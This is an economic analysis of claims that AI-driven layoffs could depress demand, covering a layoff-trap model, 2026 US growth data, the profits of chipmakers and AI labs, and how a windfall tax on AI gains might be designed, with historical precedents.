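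Krugman's one exception is that AI could cause a recession if the people or companies it hurts have heavy debts, because they would then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but Citrini devotes much of its memo to such debts. A borrower whose salary falls by three-quarters still owes the same mortgage payment, even if other things get cheaper. In Citrini's scenario, these households keep paying the mortgage but give up all discretionary spending. Private lenders have also made large loans to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions.

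Debt is the strongest part of Citrini's reply, but it has limits. In the story, the borrowers made down payments of 20%, and house prices have fallen by 11% in San Francisco, the worst-hit city Citrini lists. Most of the borrowers could still sell their homes and repay their loans. Mortgage losses would threaten the banks only if prices fell much further or many owners had to sell at once. A debt crisis is also a different problem from ghost GDP, and regulators could reduce the risk by limiting risky loans, whatever happens to AI profits.

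### Investment can replace consumption for a long time

Citadel thinks AI would cause a lasting slump only if adoption became much faster, AI replaced nearly all labor, computing power was unlimited, there were few good investments for the profits, and the government did not help, all at the same time. It thinks democracies would probably respond. It also expects the rising cost of computing to slow the replacement of workers, which would act as the brake that Citrini says the loop lacks.

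Citadel's requirement that nearly all labor be replaced is too strict. In the example above, demand falls after companies move only $100 million from wages to profits, if nothing offsets it. Shah's 5% loss of white-collar jobs could cause an ordinary recession. But Citadel was writing about a permanent slump, and its list is more convincing as a set of conditions for one.

Investment is most likely to fill the gap, because AI requires so much of it. But an economy can then grow for years without most households feeling richer. Lichtenberg gives the example of Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this "Engels' pause", after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, and thinks the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute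 wrote in February that "profits are gaining ground versus wages", with recent productivity gains going mostly to companies.

Engels' pause supports Shah's concern about who gets the gains from AI, but not his prediction about demand, because investment and exports kept British factories busy as the country industrialized during the pause. A government might want to tax AI profits for the sake of fairness even if total spending never fell.

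### Interest rates and public money

A central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates. Citrini says this would not work because expensive credit did not cause the problem, and an AI agent would still be cheaper than a product manager at an interest rate of zero. But lower rates can raise demand without saving the product manager's job if they lead someone else to borrow and spend more, on a house or a factory, say. In Citrini's own story, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months. That would normally make mortgages cheaper, although banks may not lend to people who fear for their jobs.

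The government could also borrow to pay for checks to households, or the central bank could create the money. After the pandemic, checks like these added to inflation because people had more money to spend while factories and shops were producing less. If AI raised output while demand was weak, the checks would be less likely to cause inflation, and no new tax would be necessary in the short run. Citrini argues that Congress would debate the checks for too long. That is a reasonable fear, but a windfall tax also needs a vote in Congress, and it usually takes longer to collect than checks take to send.

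### Why companies might not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2 March 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might not stop layoffs before the damage is done, even if everyone can see that layoffs will reduce sales. The paper cites the Citrini note as an example of the view that nothing would stop this process.

In their model, several identical companies sell the same product. Each company decides what share of its jobs to give to AI, and each further job is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the product, and those who lose their jobs recover part of their pay through new work or benefits. In the basic version, wages stay fixed and the companies' owners buy none of the product. Every company knows exactly how layoffs affect sales.

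Suppose a job pays $100,000 and AI can do it for $30,000, so a company saves $70,000 by automating it. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the remaining $70,000 on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions for illustration.) The companies share that loss equally, because weaker demand lowers the price for all of them. If there are ten companies, the one that cut the job loses $3,500 and its nine rivals lose $31,500 between them.

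A company therefore gains $66,500 from automating the job, while the industry as a whole gains only $35,000. Each company automates a share of its jobs equal to (s - d/N)/k, where s is the saving per job, d is the lost sales per job, N is the number of companies, and k is how quickly further jobs become harder to automate. The share that would maximize the industry's total profit is smaller, at (s - d)/k. In the example, companies automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. The ratio approaches 2 as the number of companies grows.

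The conflict is sharper if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $70,000 per job, a company saves $30,000 for each job it automates, but the industry loses $35,000 in sales, leaving the companies $5,000 worse off together. The company that automates the job still gains $26,500, whatever its rivals do. If all jobs are equally easy to automate, every company replaces its entire staff, and they all earn less than if none had automated. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each company would profit from breaking it.

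Competition makes this problem worse. A monopoly would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. In the model, the risk is greatest in industries with many small companies. More productive AI also increases the risk, because each company hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but those gains cancel out when they all do it.

These results matter for Shah's proposal because a tax on profits would not change how many jobs the companies in the model automate. The choice that earns a company the most before a 20% tax also leaves it the most afterwards. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, raises sales but does not change the gain from replacing a worker. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the model, only a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes rivals,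 fully corrects the problem. That tax is $31,500 per job in the ten-company example. To collect it, the government would have to find out which jobs AI had taken over.

A profit tax could still help if the government spent the money on people who had lost their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that when these workers recover more of their lost income, each layoff reduces sales by less, and there is less reason to discourage automation. On this view, how the government spends the proceeds of a windfall tax matters more than the tax itself.

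The model is less useful for judging whether the whole economy would shrink. It has a single industry and no central bank, and it does not track money that people don't spend on the product. Companies in the model also keep producing and selling the same amount, so weaker demand lowers prices and profits rather than output. That can explain why companies might regret their layoffs, but it is not the recession in the Citrini story. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers would spend less in all of them. But the owners' extra spending and investment would also reach those industries.

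They do test what happens if owners buy the product too, and the result depends heavily on how much cheaper AI is than the people it replaces. When AI saves $70,000 per job, the problem disappears if owners spend at least half of their profits on the product, but when it saves only $30,000, no amount of spending by owners is enough.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting would normally raise profits. They say layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce a visible effect, and they describe the paper as a warning about a weakness in the economy. The Bank of America analysts saw profits rising relative to wages in February, which fits Engels' pause better than a layoff trap.

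### American consumers in 2026

US consumer spending has grown strongly this year. It rose at an annual rate of 3.8% after inflation in the third quarter, the same rate as in the second, according to first estimates reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Households spent more on cars, furniture, clothes, restaurants and hotels, which are among the first things professionals would cut if they were worried about their jobs.

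The government has since raised its estimates. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Private demand, which leaves out trade, inventories and government spending, grew at 5.8%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending as well as investment in AI and software.

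AI investment also made a large contribution. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Some of that money went abroad as imports of chips and other AI goods surged. Housing investment fell by 3.3%, its sixth drop in seven quarters, which Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, links to high mortgage rates. Rainey adds that data centers are displacing home building. So investment can hold up total demand, as Citadel argued, while making it harder for some households to get what they want.

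Inflation is also a sign that demand is not too weak. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and 3.3% higher excluding food and energy. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is likely to raise its interest rate, now in a range of 3.75% to 4%, by a quarter of a percentage point on 9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Tariffs and energy costs have also pushed prices up, so strong demand is only part of the cause. But the Fed would hardly be raising rates if it expected lost salaries to cause a slump soon. If they did cause one later, it could cut rates by almost four percentage points before reaching zero.

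None of this refutes the Citrini story, in which the economy also booms in 2026 and falls into recession the following year. In that story, high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. More importantly, the large loss of white-collar jobs that is supposed to start the loop has not happened, so the later steps are untested. But pay is still reaching households. Xinhua reports that private wages and salaries were among the main reasons personal income rose by 0.7% in October.

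The recent rise in household saving looks a little like the story, in which people save more because they fear for their jobs. Households saved 2.7% of their after-tax income in June, according to the bureau's *Personal Income and Outlays, June 2026* (2026), and 4.1% in October. On an income of about $24 trillion, the difference is roughly $340 billion a year, more than the fall in spending that Shah's 5% would cause at the average ratio. October spending was also flat after inflation.

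There are less worrying explanations. Income in October included one-time payments from a Medicare premium rebate, and people often save such money at first. The June figure is also a first estimate, which the bureau may since have revised. Forecasters still expect spending to grow, but more slowly. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites estimates that private demand is growing at an annual rate of 2.9% in the fourth quarter, half its pace in the third.

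## Who is gaining from AI: chipmakers, data centers and foundation labs

When AI does work that an employer used to pay a person to do, the salary money goes to someone else. Shah expects chipmakers, data centers and foundation labs to gain the most, and middlemen such as insurers and banks to lose. Citrini Research adds software companies and delivery platforms to the losers.

### Why middlemen would lose

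Citrini thinks many companies profit from their customers' lack of time and patience. Few people check five websites before buying a box of protein bars, or look for a new insurer every year. An AI agent could do both at almost no cost. The table shows how this affects six kinds of business in Citrini's scenario.

| Business | What it earns now | What happens in the story | When |
|---|---|---|---|
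| Business software | Yearly subscriptions | Customers threaten to build their own with AI, and one wins a 30% discount | Summer 2026 |
| Travel booking sites | Commission on bookings | Agents put together whole trips more cheaply | End of 2026 |
| Delivery apps | A cut of each delivery fee | New rivals pass 90% to 95% of the fee to the driver | Early 2027 |
| Insurers | 15% to 20% of premiums from customers who renew out of habit | Agents look for a better policy every year | Early 2027 |
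| Estate agents | 2.5% to 3% for acting for a buyer | The usual rate in big cities drops below 1% | March 2027 |
| Card issuers | Most of a 2% to 3% fee on each purchase | Agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value | April 2027 |

The software discount is larger than it looks because the seller had expected to raise its price by 5%. On a $500,000 contract, the seller would have billed $525,000 but gets $350,000, a third less.

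In the story, customers keep most of the money that middlemen lose, so little of it reaches the labs. The change starts with an open-source shopping agent from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of AI models. Similar agents soon run on people's own phones, where they can find a cheaper insurance policy without anyone having to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

Insurers and banks also employ many office staff, so they could save on wages while they lose fees. Based on Citrini's numbers, insurers' savings would probably be much too small to make up for the loss. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $100 million in staff costs would save $15 million a year by replacing staff with AI on the terms in Citrini's main example, but it could lose $150 million to $200 million in premiums. The industry as a whole would lose a smaller share of its premiums, since a customer who leaves one insurer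 usually joins another.

The case against banks is weaker. Citrini's story is mainly about card fees, but most banks earn much of their income from interest on loans, which a cheaper way to pay does not affect. It is also unclear why a shopper's agent would avoid cards, since the shop pays the card fee and the shopper often gets part of it back as rewards. The agent would have a reason to switch only if the shop offered a discount worth more than the rewards.

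### Following $30 million

Citrini's imaginary company spends $30 million a year less on staff, pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers and keeps the other $15 million. So half of the gain goes to a company outside Shah's three groups, perhaps a law firm or a supermarket chain. If its rivals make the same savings and competition forces it to cut prices, saving its customers, say, $10 million a year, it keeps only $5 million.

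This does not fit Citrini's own story, in which the gains go "almost entirely to the owners of compute" and the labs' shareholders. Another of Citrini's figures, $200 a month for an AI agent that does the work of a $180,000 product manager, fits even worse. The agent would cost $2,400 a year, so the employer would keep $177,600, almost 99% of the salary.

The price of AI determines how each lost salary is split between employers and AI suppliers. Suppliers will get more if computing becomes expensive, as Citadel Securities expects, and employers will keep more if AI keeps getting cheaper, as Citrini expects. Cheap AI would also make mass layoffs most likely. So in the future that worries Shah most, chipmakers, data centers and foundation labs might get the smallest share of each lost salary, although they could still make a lot of money because AI would replace many more people.

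The suppliers' $15 million is also revenue, and they have their own costs. At Anthropic's operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, $15 million of sales would produce a loss of about $500,000, compared with about $16 million at OpenAI's margin. In this example, only the company that cut its staff would make a clear profit.

### Most of the visible profit is in chips

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models, earned nearly three times as much in operating profit last quarter as OpenAI and Anthropic took in sales. The Nvidia figures in the table come from the company's own results, and those for the labs come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

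| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | To 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million loss | 3 cents loss |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss, before staff share awards | $1.09 loss |

Nvidia's operating profit has more than doubled in a year, from $36.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's chips, and companies such as SK Hynix supply the memory. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion, which covers manufacturing, memory, assembly and everything else that went into the products it sold. Even if all of that had been profit for the suppliers, Nvidia would still have earned more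 than two and a half times their combined profit from those products.

The suppliers have other customers, so their total earnings from AI are larger than this comparison suggests. They also have a lot of work ahead, as Nvidia's supply commitments have grown from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Investors have been keen to fund memory makers too. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion from a share listing in July. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* ranks that listing behind only those of Anthropic and SpaceX.

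### Data centers sell to the labs and own part of them

AI profits are harder to identify at the big data-center owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already made large profits from online shopping, office software and advertising before the AI boom, so their total profits are a poor measure of what they earn from AI. A tax on AI gains would need some way to separate those gains from the companies' other profits.

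Accounting rules also delay the effect of AI spending on profits. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-center products to the largest cloud companies in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia records the sale at once, but a cloud company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it. If that is five years, the $60.1 billion reduces the buyers' profits by only about $3 billion a quarter. Their later profits will be lower if the chips wear out or become outdated sooner than expected.

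Cloud companies can earn money from an AI lab by renting it computing power and selling its models to their customers, and some also own part of the lab. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, among Anthropic's early investors, Amazon and Google stood to gain the most from its stock market listing. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic and in dozens of other AI companies.

Many of the companies gaining from AI buy from each other, so adding up their sales can count the same money several times. Suppose an employer pays a lab $15 million, the lab spends $10 million of that on computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $6 million on chips. The lab, cloud company and chipmaker report $31 million in total sales, though only $15 million came from the employer. Adding up their profits instead avoids the double counting, because each company subtracts what it paid the next.

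### Labs have the sales but not yet the profits

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Much of it came from customers who use its models for programming. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter and was nearly three times its level a year earlier.

When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80. Profit is the same either way, because Anthropic's method also counts the $20 as a cost. OpenAI's sales may therefore be somewhat closer to Anthropic's than the table suggests, but the difference in method doesn't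 affect the comparison of their losses.

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss excludes the shares it pays staff. These cost another $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that cites the Wall Street Journal. Including them, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure, which shows a 15% margin, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Whether Anthropic made or lost money last quarter therefore depends on which costs are counted, and lawmakers would have to settle that before setting a baseline for a windfall tax on its profits.

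The labs could become very profitable if their sales keep growing faster than their costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters, but it won some of its new sales with large price cuts. Price competition leaves more of the gain with the employers who buy AI.

On the adjusted figures, OpenAI had costs of $20.9 billion in the third quarter and revenue of $10 billion. An operating loss is not the same as cash spent, but over time investors have to cover most of the gap. Much of what OpenAI pays for chips and data centers is therefore investors' money, spent in the hope of future sales. The large cloud companies, by contrast, can pay for chips with earnings from their older businesses.

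Nvidia's profits depend on how much computing capacity its customers are building. They can soar before AI has replaced many people, and they could fall while layoffs are rising if companies have already bought most of the chips they need. This weakens the link between the profits Shah would tax and the workers he wants to help. A government that taxed Nvidia's profits now would mainly be collecting money from an investment boom, though it could save that money for workers who lose their jobs later.

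### Shareholders can get rich without a profit

Anthropic's owners made large gains this year while the company was reporting an operating loss. As of June, its most recent valuation was $965 billion. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its first sale of shares to the public, a record for an initial public offering. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. That lifted the company's value from about $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News.

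The first-day gain of roughly $250 billion was about 15 times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. None of it counts as profit for Anthropic, which received $83 for each new share regardless of the later price. Investors who bought in the offering were ahead by about $14 billion at the close. The rest of the gain went to people and companies that already owned shares, including thousands of employees who became millionaires.

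Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The offering was only about 5% of the company, so small investors could have bought up to about 1% of Anthropic at the offer price.

Nvidia's shareholders, by contrast, saw the company's value fall from more than $5 trillion in October 2025 to $3.6 trillion on 19 November, even though its quarterly net profit doubled over the year, from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion. Investors had begun to doubt that the spending on AI would pay off, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal. Nvidia did return $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

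Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* quotes a comment that Anthropic's volatility was unsurprising, given people's "wildly different opinions" about how profitable it will be. The shares opened at $111.50 and later fell as low as $73.85, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026). On 3 December they traded at about $122, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). An investor who bought at the opening price and sold at the low lost 34%, while one who paid $83 and held until 3 December was up 47%.

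Much of the employees' wealth is still on paper. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Restrictions on other sales last up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. Anthropic's chief financial officer has already sold $75 million of stock.

A tax on company profits would miss all these gains. The United States generally taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, though employees usually owe income tax on shares they receive as pay. Some campaigners want to tax the new fortunes directly. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) warns that AI money will provide "billions more to shape the rules" for the industry. But a tax on share values would sometimes apply to gains that later disappear. If the government also taxed the profits that investors had expected, it would partly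 tax the same gain twice.

### Winners and losers since February

Nvidia and both labs, which Shah counts among the winners, have grown very quickly. Nvidia's sales rose 20% in its latest quarter, and it expects them to rise again, to about $130 billion, in the current one. In the Citrini story, chipmakers also keep thriving after the rest of the economy begins to suffer, but that wider suffering has not yet happened in reality.

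Their shares have been volatile, as Shah's warning would suggest. US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Four days later, AI infrastructure shares surged on news of Huang's return, while Anthropic's fell (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). Anthropic then gained 34% in the week to 2 December, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, gained 23% and 18%.

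The wider market has recovered from the February sell-off. The S&P 500 was at about 7,419 on 2 December, 8.5% above its close on 23 February. In Citrini's story, the index nears 8,000 in October 2026 and then crashes. The actual market has so far risen less than that and has not crashed.

It is too early to tell whether Shah is right about most of the businesses he expects to lose from AI. By Citrini's dates, only software companies and travel sites should be in serious trouble by now, and card issuers should not be until April 2027. The recent job losses at insurers and computer systems design firms are ambiguous, because a company can cut jobs when it is losing customers or when AI has made it more profitable.

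Middlemen could lose their fee income even when consumer spending is strong, as it has been this year. A delivery app, for example, can carry more meals than ever and still lose money if rivals charge much lower commissions. Commission rates, card fees and the discounts software companies give at renewal would therefore be better tests of Shah's prediction than total sales or employment.

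## What a windfall tax is, and how it would apply to AI

Shah's proposal refers to both incremental gains, meaning any rise in profit, and windfall gains. Taxing one rather than the other would make little difference to a chipmaker in a boom, but it could matter a lot to an AI lab that has just stopped losing money. A tax on incremental gains could take most of the lab's first profit, while a carefully designed windfall tax would take nothing.

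*Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), divides a company's profit into a normal return and excess profit, which economists also call rent. The normal return is what the owners could have earned on a safe investment, plus something extra for the risk they took. Excess profit is anything above that, and it usually comes from having little competition or owning something scarce, like an oil field that is cheap to drill. Strictly speaking, a windfall is excess profit that nobody foresaw, such as the gains from a sudden war. In tax debates, the word usually covers all excess profit, as it does in the examples below.

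Suppose a chipmaker builds a factory expecting a profit of $10 billion a year, just enough to justify the cost. A chip shortage then drives up prices, and the profit reaches $30 billion a year. The incremental gain is $20 billion, and all of it is a windfall because the owners would have built the factory without it.

A lab might lose $5 billion a year for four years and then earn $3 billion. Its incremental gain would be $8 billion, the change from a $5 billion loss to a $3 billion profit. It would have no windfall yet, because it would have earned back only $3 billion of the $20 billion in losses its investors covered.

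The windfall is harder to measure at a bank that replaces clerks with software. If the bank spends $2 billion on AI and saves $500 million a year in wages, a normal return of 10% would account for $200 million of the annual saving, and the other $300 million would be a windfall. But a tax inspector would struggle to identify that $300 million in the bank's accounts, because interest rates and bad loans also affect its profits. Competition may also force the bank to pass the gain on to its customers, leaving less to tax even though the clerks are still out of work.

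### The baseline decides who pays

Most windfall taxes on profits follow one formula:

tax = rate × max(0, profit − baseline)

The "max" means that a company earning less than its baseline owes no windfall tax. Governments usually set the baseline in one of two ways, both of which date back to the First World War. The first uses the company's average profit over several earlier years, which comes close to taxing incremental gains. The second uses a normal return on the company's capital, say 10%, which comes closer to taxing windfalls.

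The table applies both to an invented chipmaker and an invented AI lab, neither of which has debt, at a tax rate of 40%. The chipmaker has $100 billion of capital. It earned $12 billion, $14 billion and $16 billion in the past three years, and earns $60 billion this year. The lab raised $40 billion from investors and lost $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion over the same three years, which leaves it with $22 billion of capital. This year it earns $5 billion, its first profit.

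| Company | Baseline | Profit above baseline | Tax | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Past average: $14 billion | $46 billion | $18.4 billion | 31% |
| Chipmaker | 10% of capital: $10 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | 33% |
| Lab | Past average, with a minimum of zero: $0 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 40% |
| Lab | 10% of remaining capital: $2.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.1 billion | 22% |

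The choice of baseline barely affects the chipmaker's tax but nearly doubles the lab's. The lab's actual past average is a loss of $6 billion. If lawmakers used that figure, the "excess" would be $11 billion, more than twice what the lab earned, and the tax would take 88% of its profit. Setting the minimum baseline at zero prevents this but still treats all of the lab's first profit as a windfall. The lab then pays a larger share of its profit than a chipmaker that earned a 60% return on its capital in a single year.

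The capital baseline is fairer to the lab but ignores the losses its investors have borne. At 10% a year, their $40 billion would have grown to $53 billion in three years. The lab has $22 billion, so it is $31 billion behind. If the government let the lab carry forward its losses and unused allowances with interest, the lab would owe nothing until it had closed that gap. Hebous and colleagues stress the importance of interest because a deduction is worth less the longer a company has to wait for it.

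Governments have been less generous than that in practice. Under their wartime taxes, Britain let companies carry forward unused allowances indefinitely, but the United States set a limit of five years and Canada a limit of two. Under a five-year limit, a lab that lost money for ten years would forfeit half of its allowances from those years.

Capital is also hard to measure at an AI company. An inspector can check what a chip factory cost to build, but a lab's most valuable assets are its trained models and its staff's know-how, and much of what it spent on them may never appear as an asset in its accounts. If the law let companies value these assets themselves, they would have an incentive to overvalue them, since more capital means a higher baseline and less tax.

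### Why taxing excess profit need not discourage investment

An ordinary corporate tax takes part of the normal return as well as the excess, so it makes some worthwhile projects unprofitable. Without tax, a project is worth investing in if it earns at least r + δ, where r is the normal return and δ is the yearly wear on the equipment. If shareholders provide the money, a corporate tax at rate τ raises that minimum to r/(1 − τ) + δ. With a normal return of 10% and the US rate of 21%, the minimum return after wear rises from 10% to 12.7%, so companies turn down projects that earn anything in between.

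A tax that applies only to returns above 10% doesn't change the minimum return investors need. A project that earns 30% pays 40% of the 20 points above the threshold, or 8 points, so its owners keep 22% and would still go ahead. Baunsgaard (2022) makes this case for energy companies in *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*. Gordon and Patel accept it for AI in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, writing that "taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact."

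A surprise tax on an existing factory cannot stop anyone from building it, but it can make investors wary of funding the next one. Enormous AI profits would hardly surprise investors, since Anthropic's share price makes sense only if they expect them. Anyone deciding whether to fund a lab will therefore allow for the chance that a government takes part of those profits.

High profits can also be the reward for a risky investment that most people lost money on. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten labs. Nine fail completely and one ends up worth $150 billion, so the investors turn $100 billion into $150 billion overall. If the tax is based only on the successful lab, the taxable gain is $140 billion. A 60% tax on that gain would take $84 billion and leave the investors with $66 billion, about a third less than they started with. Had they expected the tax, they would not have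 invested.

The government could solve this by sharing the losses too. If it refunded 60% of the $90 billion that the failed labs lost, its net revenue would fall to $30 billion and the investors would end up with $120 billion. A large cloud company gets something similar without a refund, because it can deduct the losses from a failed AI project against its other profits, while a bankrupt lab has no other profits.

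A temporary windfall tax can make it profitable for companies to invest in projects that lose money before tax, which Hebous and colleagues call "gold-plating". Suppose a 40% windfall tax applies for two years on top of the 21% corporate tax, and companies can deduct the full cost of new servers immediately under both. A company with excess profits that buys $1 billion of servers saves $610 million in tax, so the servers cost it $390 million. If they bring in only $500 million, after the windfall tax has ended, the company pays 21% of that and keeps $395 million, gaining $5 million after tax from a project that lost $500 million before tax.

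A lab without excess profits could not claim that saving. A temporary AI windfall tax could therefore encourage the richest cloud companies to build unneeded data centers and give them an advantage over the labs.

### Taxes on war profits

Early in the First World War, 22 countries introduced some kind of excess profits tax, and several of these taxes reappeared in the Second World War. Hebous and colleagues list the rules for many of the First World War taxes.

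| Tax | Baseline | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1915 | Average of three pre-war years, or 5% of assets | 8% to 20% |
| Canada, 1916 | 7% of capital | 25% |
| Britain, 1918 | Average of any two of the last three pre-war years, or a set percentage of capital (6% to 8%), whichever was larger | 80% |
| United States, 1918, excess profits | $3,000 plus 8% of capital | 30% and 65% |
| United States, 1918, war profits | Average of 1911 to 1913, adjusted for changes in capital | 80% |
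| United States, 1940 to 1943 | Similar methods to 1918 | 30% to 95% |

American companies in 1918 calculated both taxes and paid the larger, whereas in the 1940s they used whichever method gave the smaller bill. The war-profits tax included an adjustment worth copying. It raised a company's baseline by 10% of any capital added since before the war, so the company did not face a higher tax merely because it had grown. Cloud companies that have spent heavily on data centers could fairly ask for the same adjustment.

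These taxes raised a lot of money. Britain got 32% of its government revenue from its tax in 1918, and the United States got about 22% from its own in 1943. The British tax took much of the extra profit, but investors still did better than in peacetime. British companies earned an average of 9.8% on shareholders' capital after tax in the years before the First World War and 14.8% from 1915 to 1918.

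Governments wanted to tax profits that the war had caused, but found them very difficult to identify. A shell manufacturer was an easy case, but its steel supplier, or a grocer near the factory, was not. In the end, as the economist Carl Plehn wrote in 1920, "all profits were drawn into the net". A tax on "gains from AI" would face the same problem. Nvidia is an easy case, like the shell manufacturer, but a bank that needs fewer clerks because of AI could easily attribute its higher profit to interest rates.

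Taxing every company's excess profit, as the wartime governments did, avoids that argument. But it would also tax companies whose gains have nothing to do with AI, such as oil producers, whose profits jumped this year when the Iran war pushed up prices.

### The American oil tax of 1980

The best-known American windfall tax was charged on barrels of oil, not on profits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes it as an excise based on the price of each barrel. Price controls had held the oldest domestic oil at about $6 a barrel while the world price was about $24. When President Carter decided to lift the controls, Congress wanted part of the gain companies would make on oil they had already found.

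On most of that older oil, large oil companies paid a tax of 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price, which averaged $12.81 a barrel in 1980. At that year's average world price of $32.37, the tax was $13.69 a barrel. Congress set a lower rate and a higher base price for newly discovered oil because it accepted that companies needed to keep some of the price rise as an incentive to drill.

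The charge barely depended on what the oil cost to produce. A well with costs of $5 a barrel made a profit of $27.37 and lost half of it to the tax. A well with costs of $25 made only $7.37, less than the tax. A cap limited the charge to 90% of the profit on each barrel, which left the owner 74 cents. Owners therefore had reason to close the expensive wells first. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced US oil production by between 1.2% and 8% from 1980 to 1988.

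The revenue was a bigger disappointment. Congress's tax staff had forecast $393 billion by 1990, when some analysts expected oil to reach $50 or $60 a barrel by 1985. Instead, the price fell while inflation adjustments raised the base prices. In 1987 the tax raised $15 million, against a forecast of $52.5 billion. By 1988 oil sold for an average of $13.25, well below the base price of $19.54, so no tax was due. Congress repealed the tax that year. It had raised $80 billion in total, but the net gain was about $38 billion, mainly because oil companies could deduct the windfall tax from their taxable income and so owed less income tax.

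An excise is an even worse fit for AI. Oil has a world price that anyone can look up, whereas the price of AI work depends on the model, the task and the customer's contract. If AI prices keep falling, as Citrini Research assumes, any base price would soon be above the market price and the tax would stop raising money, even if the companies' profits were growing because they sold far more. The distinction Congress made between old and new oil would also be hard to apply, because most of the computing capacity that AI companies plan to use does not exist yet, so nearly all of it would count as new.

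Oil companies may deserve the tax more than AI companies this year. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that the oil industry was holding $272 billion of extra cash from the Iran war without raising investment, dividends or share buybacks, according to Fortune's *Trump says oil companies are 'making too much money'* (2026). Simon (2026), in *Oil companies are making billions*, reports that some members of Congress want to tax the windfall and give the money to lower-income Americans. Taxing idle cash does little harm to investment, whereas the big AI companies are spending their cash on chips and buildings about as fast as they can.

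### Europe's crisis tax

The European Union chose to tax actual profits when energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its "solidarity contribution" of October 2022 set a rate of at least 33% on fossil fuel companies' excess profits for 2022, 2023 or both. Excess profits were taxable profits more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021. Member states could use their own equivalent measures instead, according to the European Commission's *Solidarity contribution and enacted equivalent measures*.

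If a company had lost money on average in those four years, the regulation set its average at zero. The invented lab would therefore pay 33% of its entire first profit, because a 20% margin on zero is still zero. This rule probably mattered little for oil producers, most of which had been profitable for decades, but it would normally apply to the AI labs.

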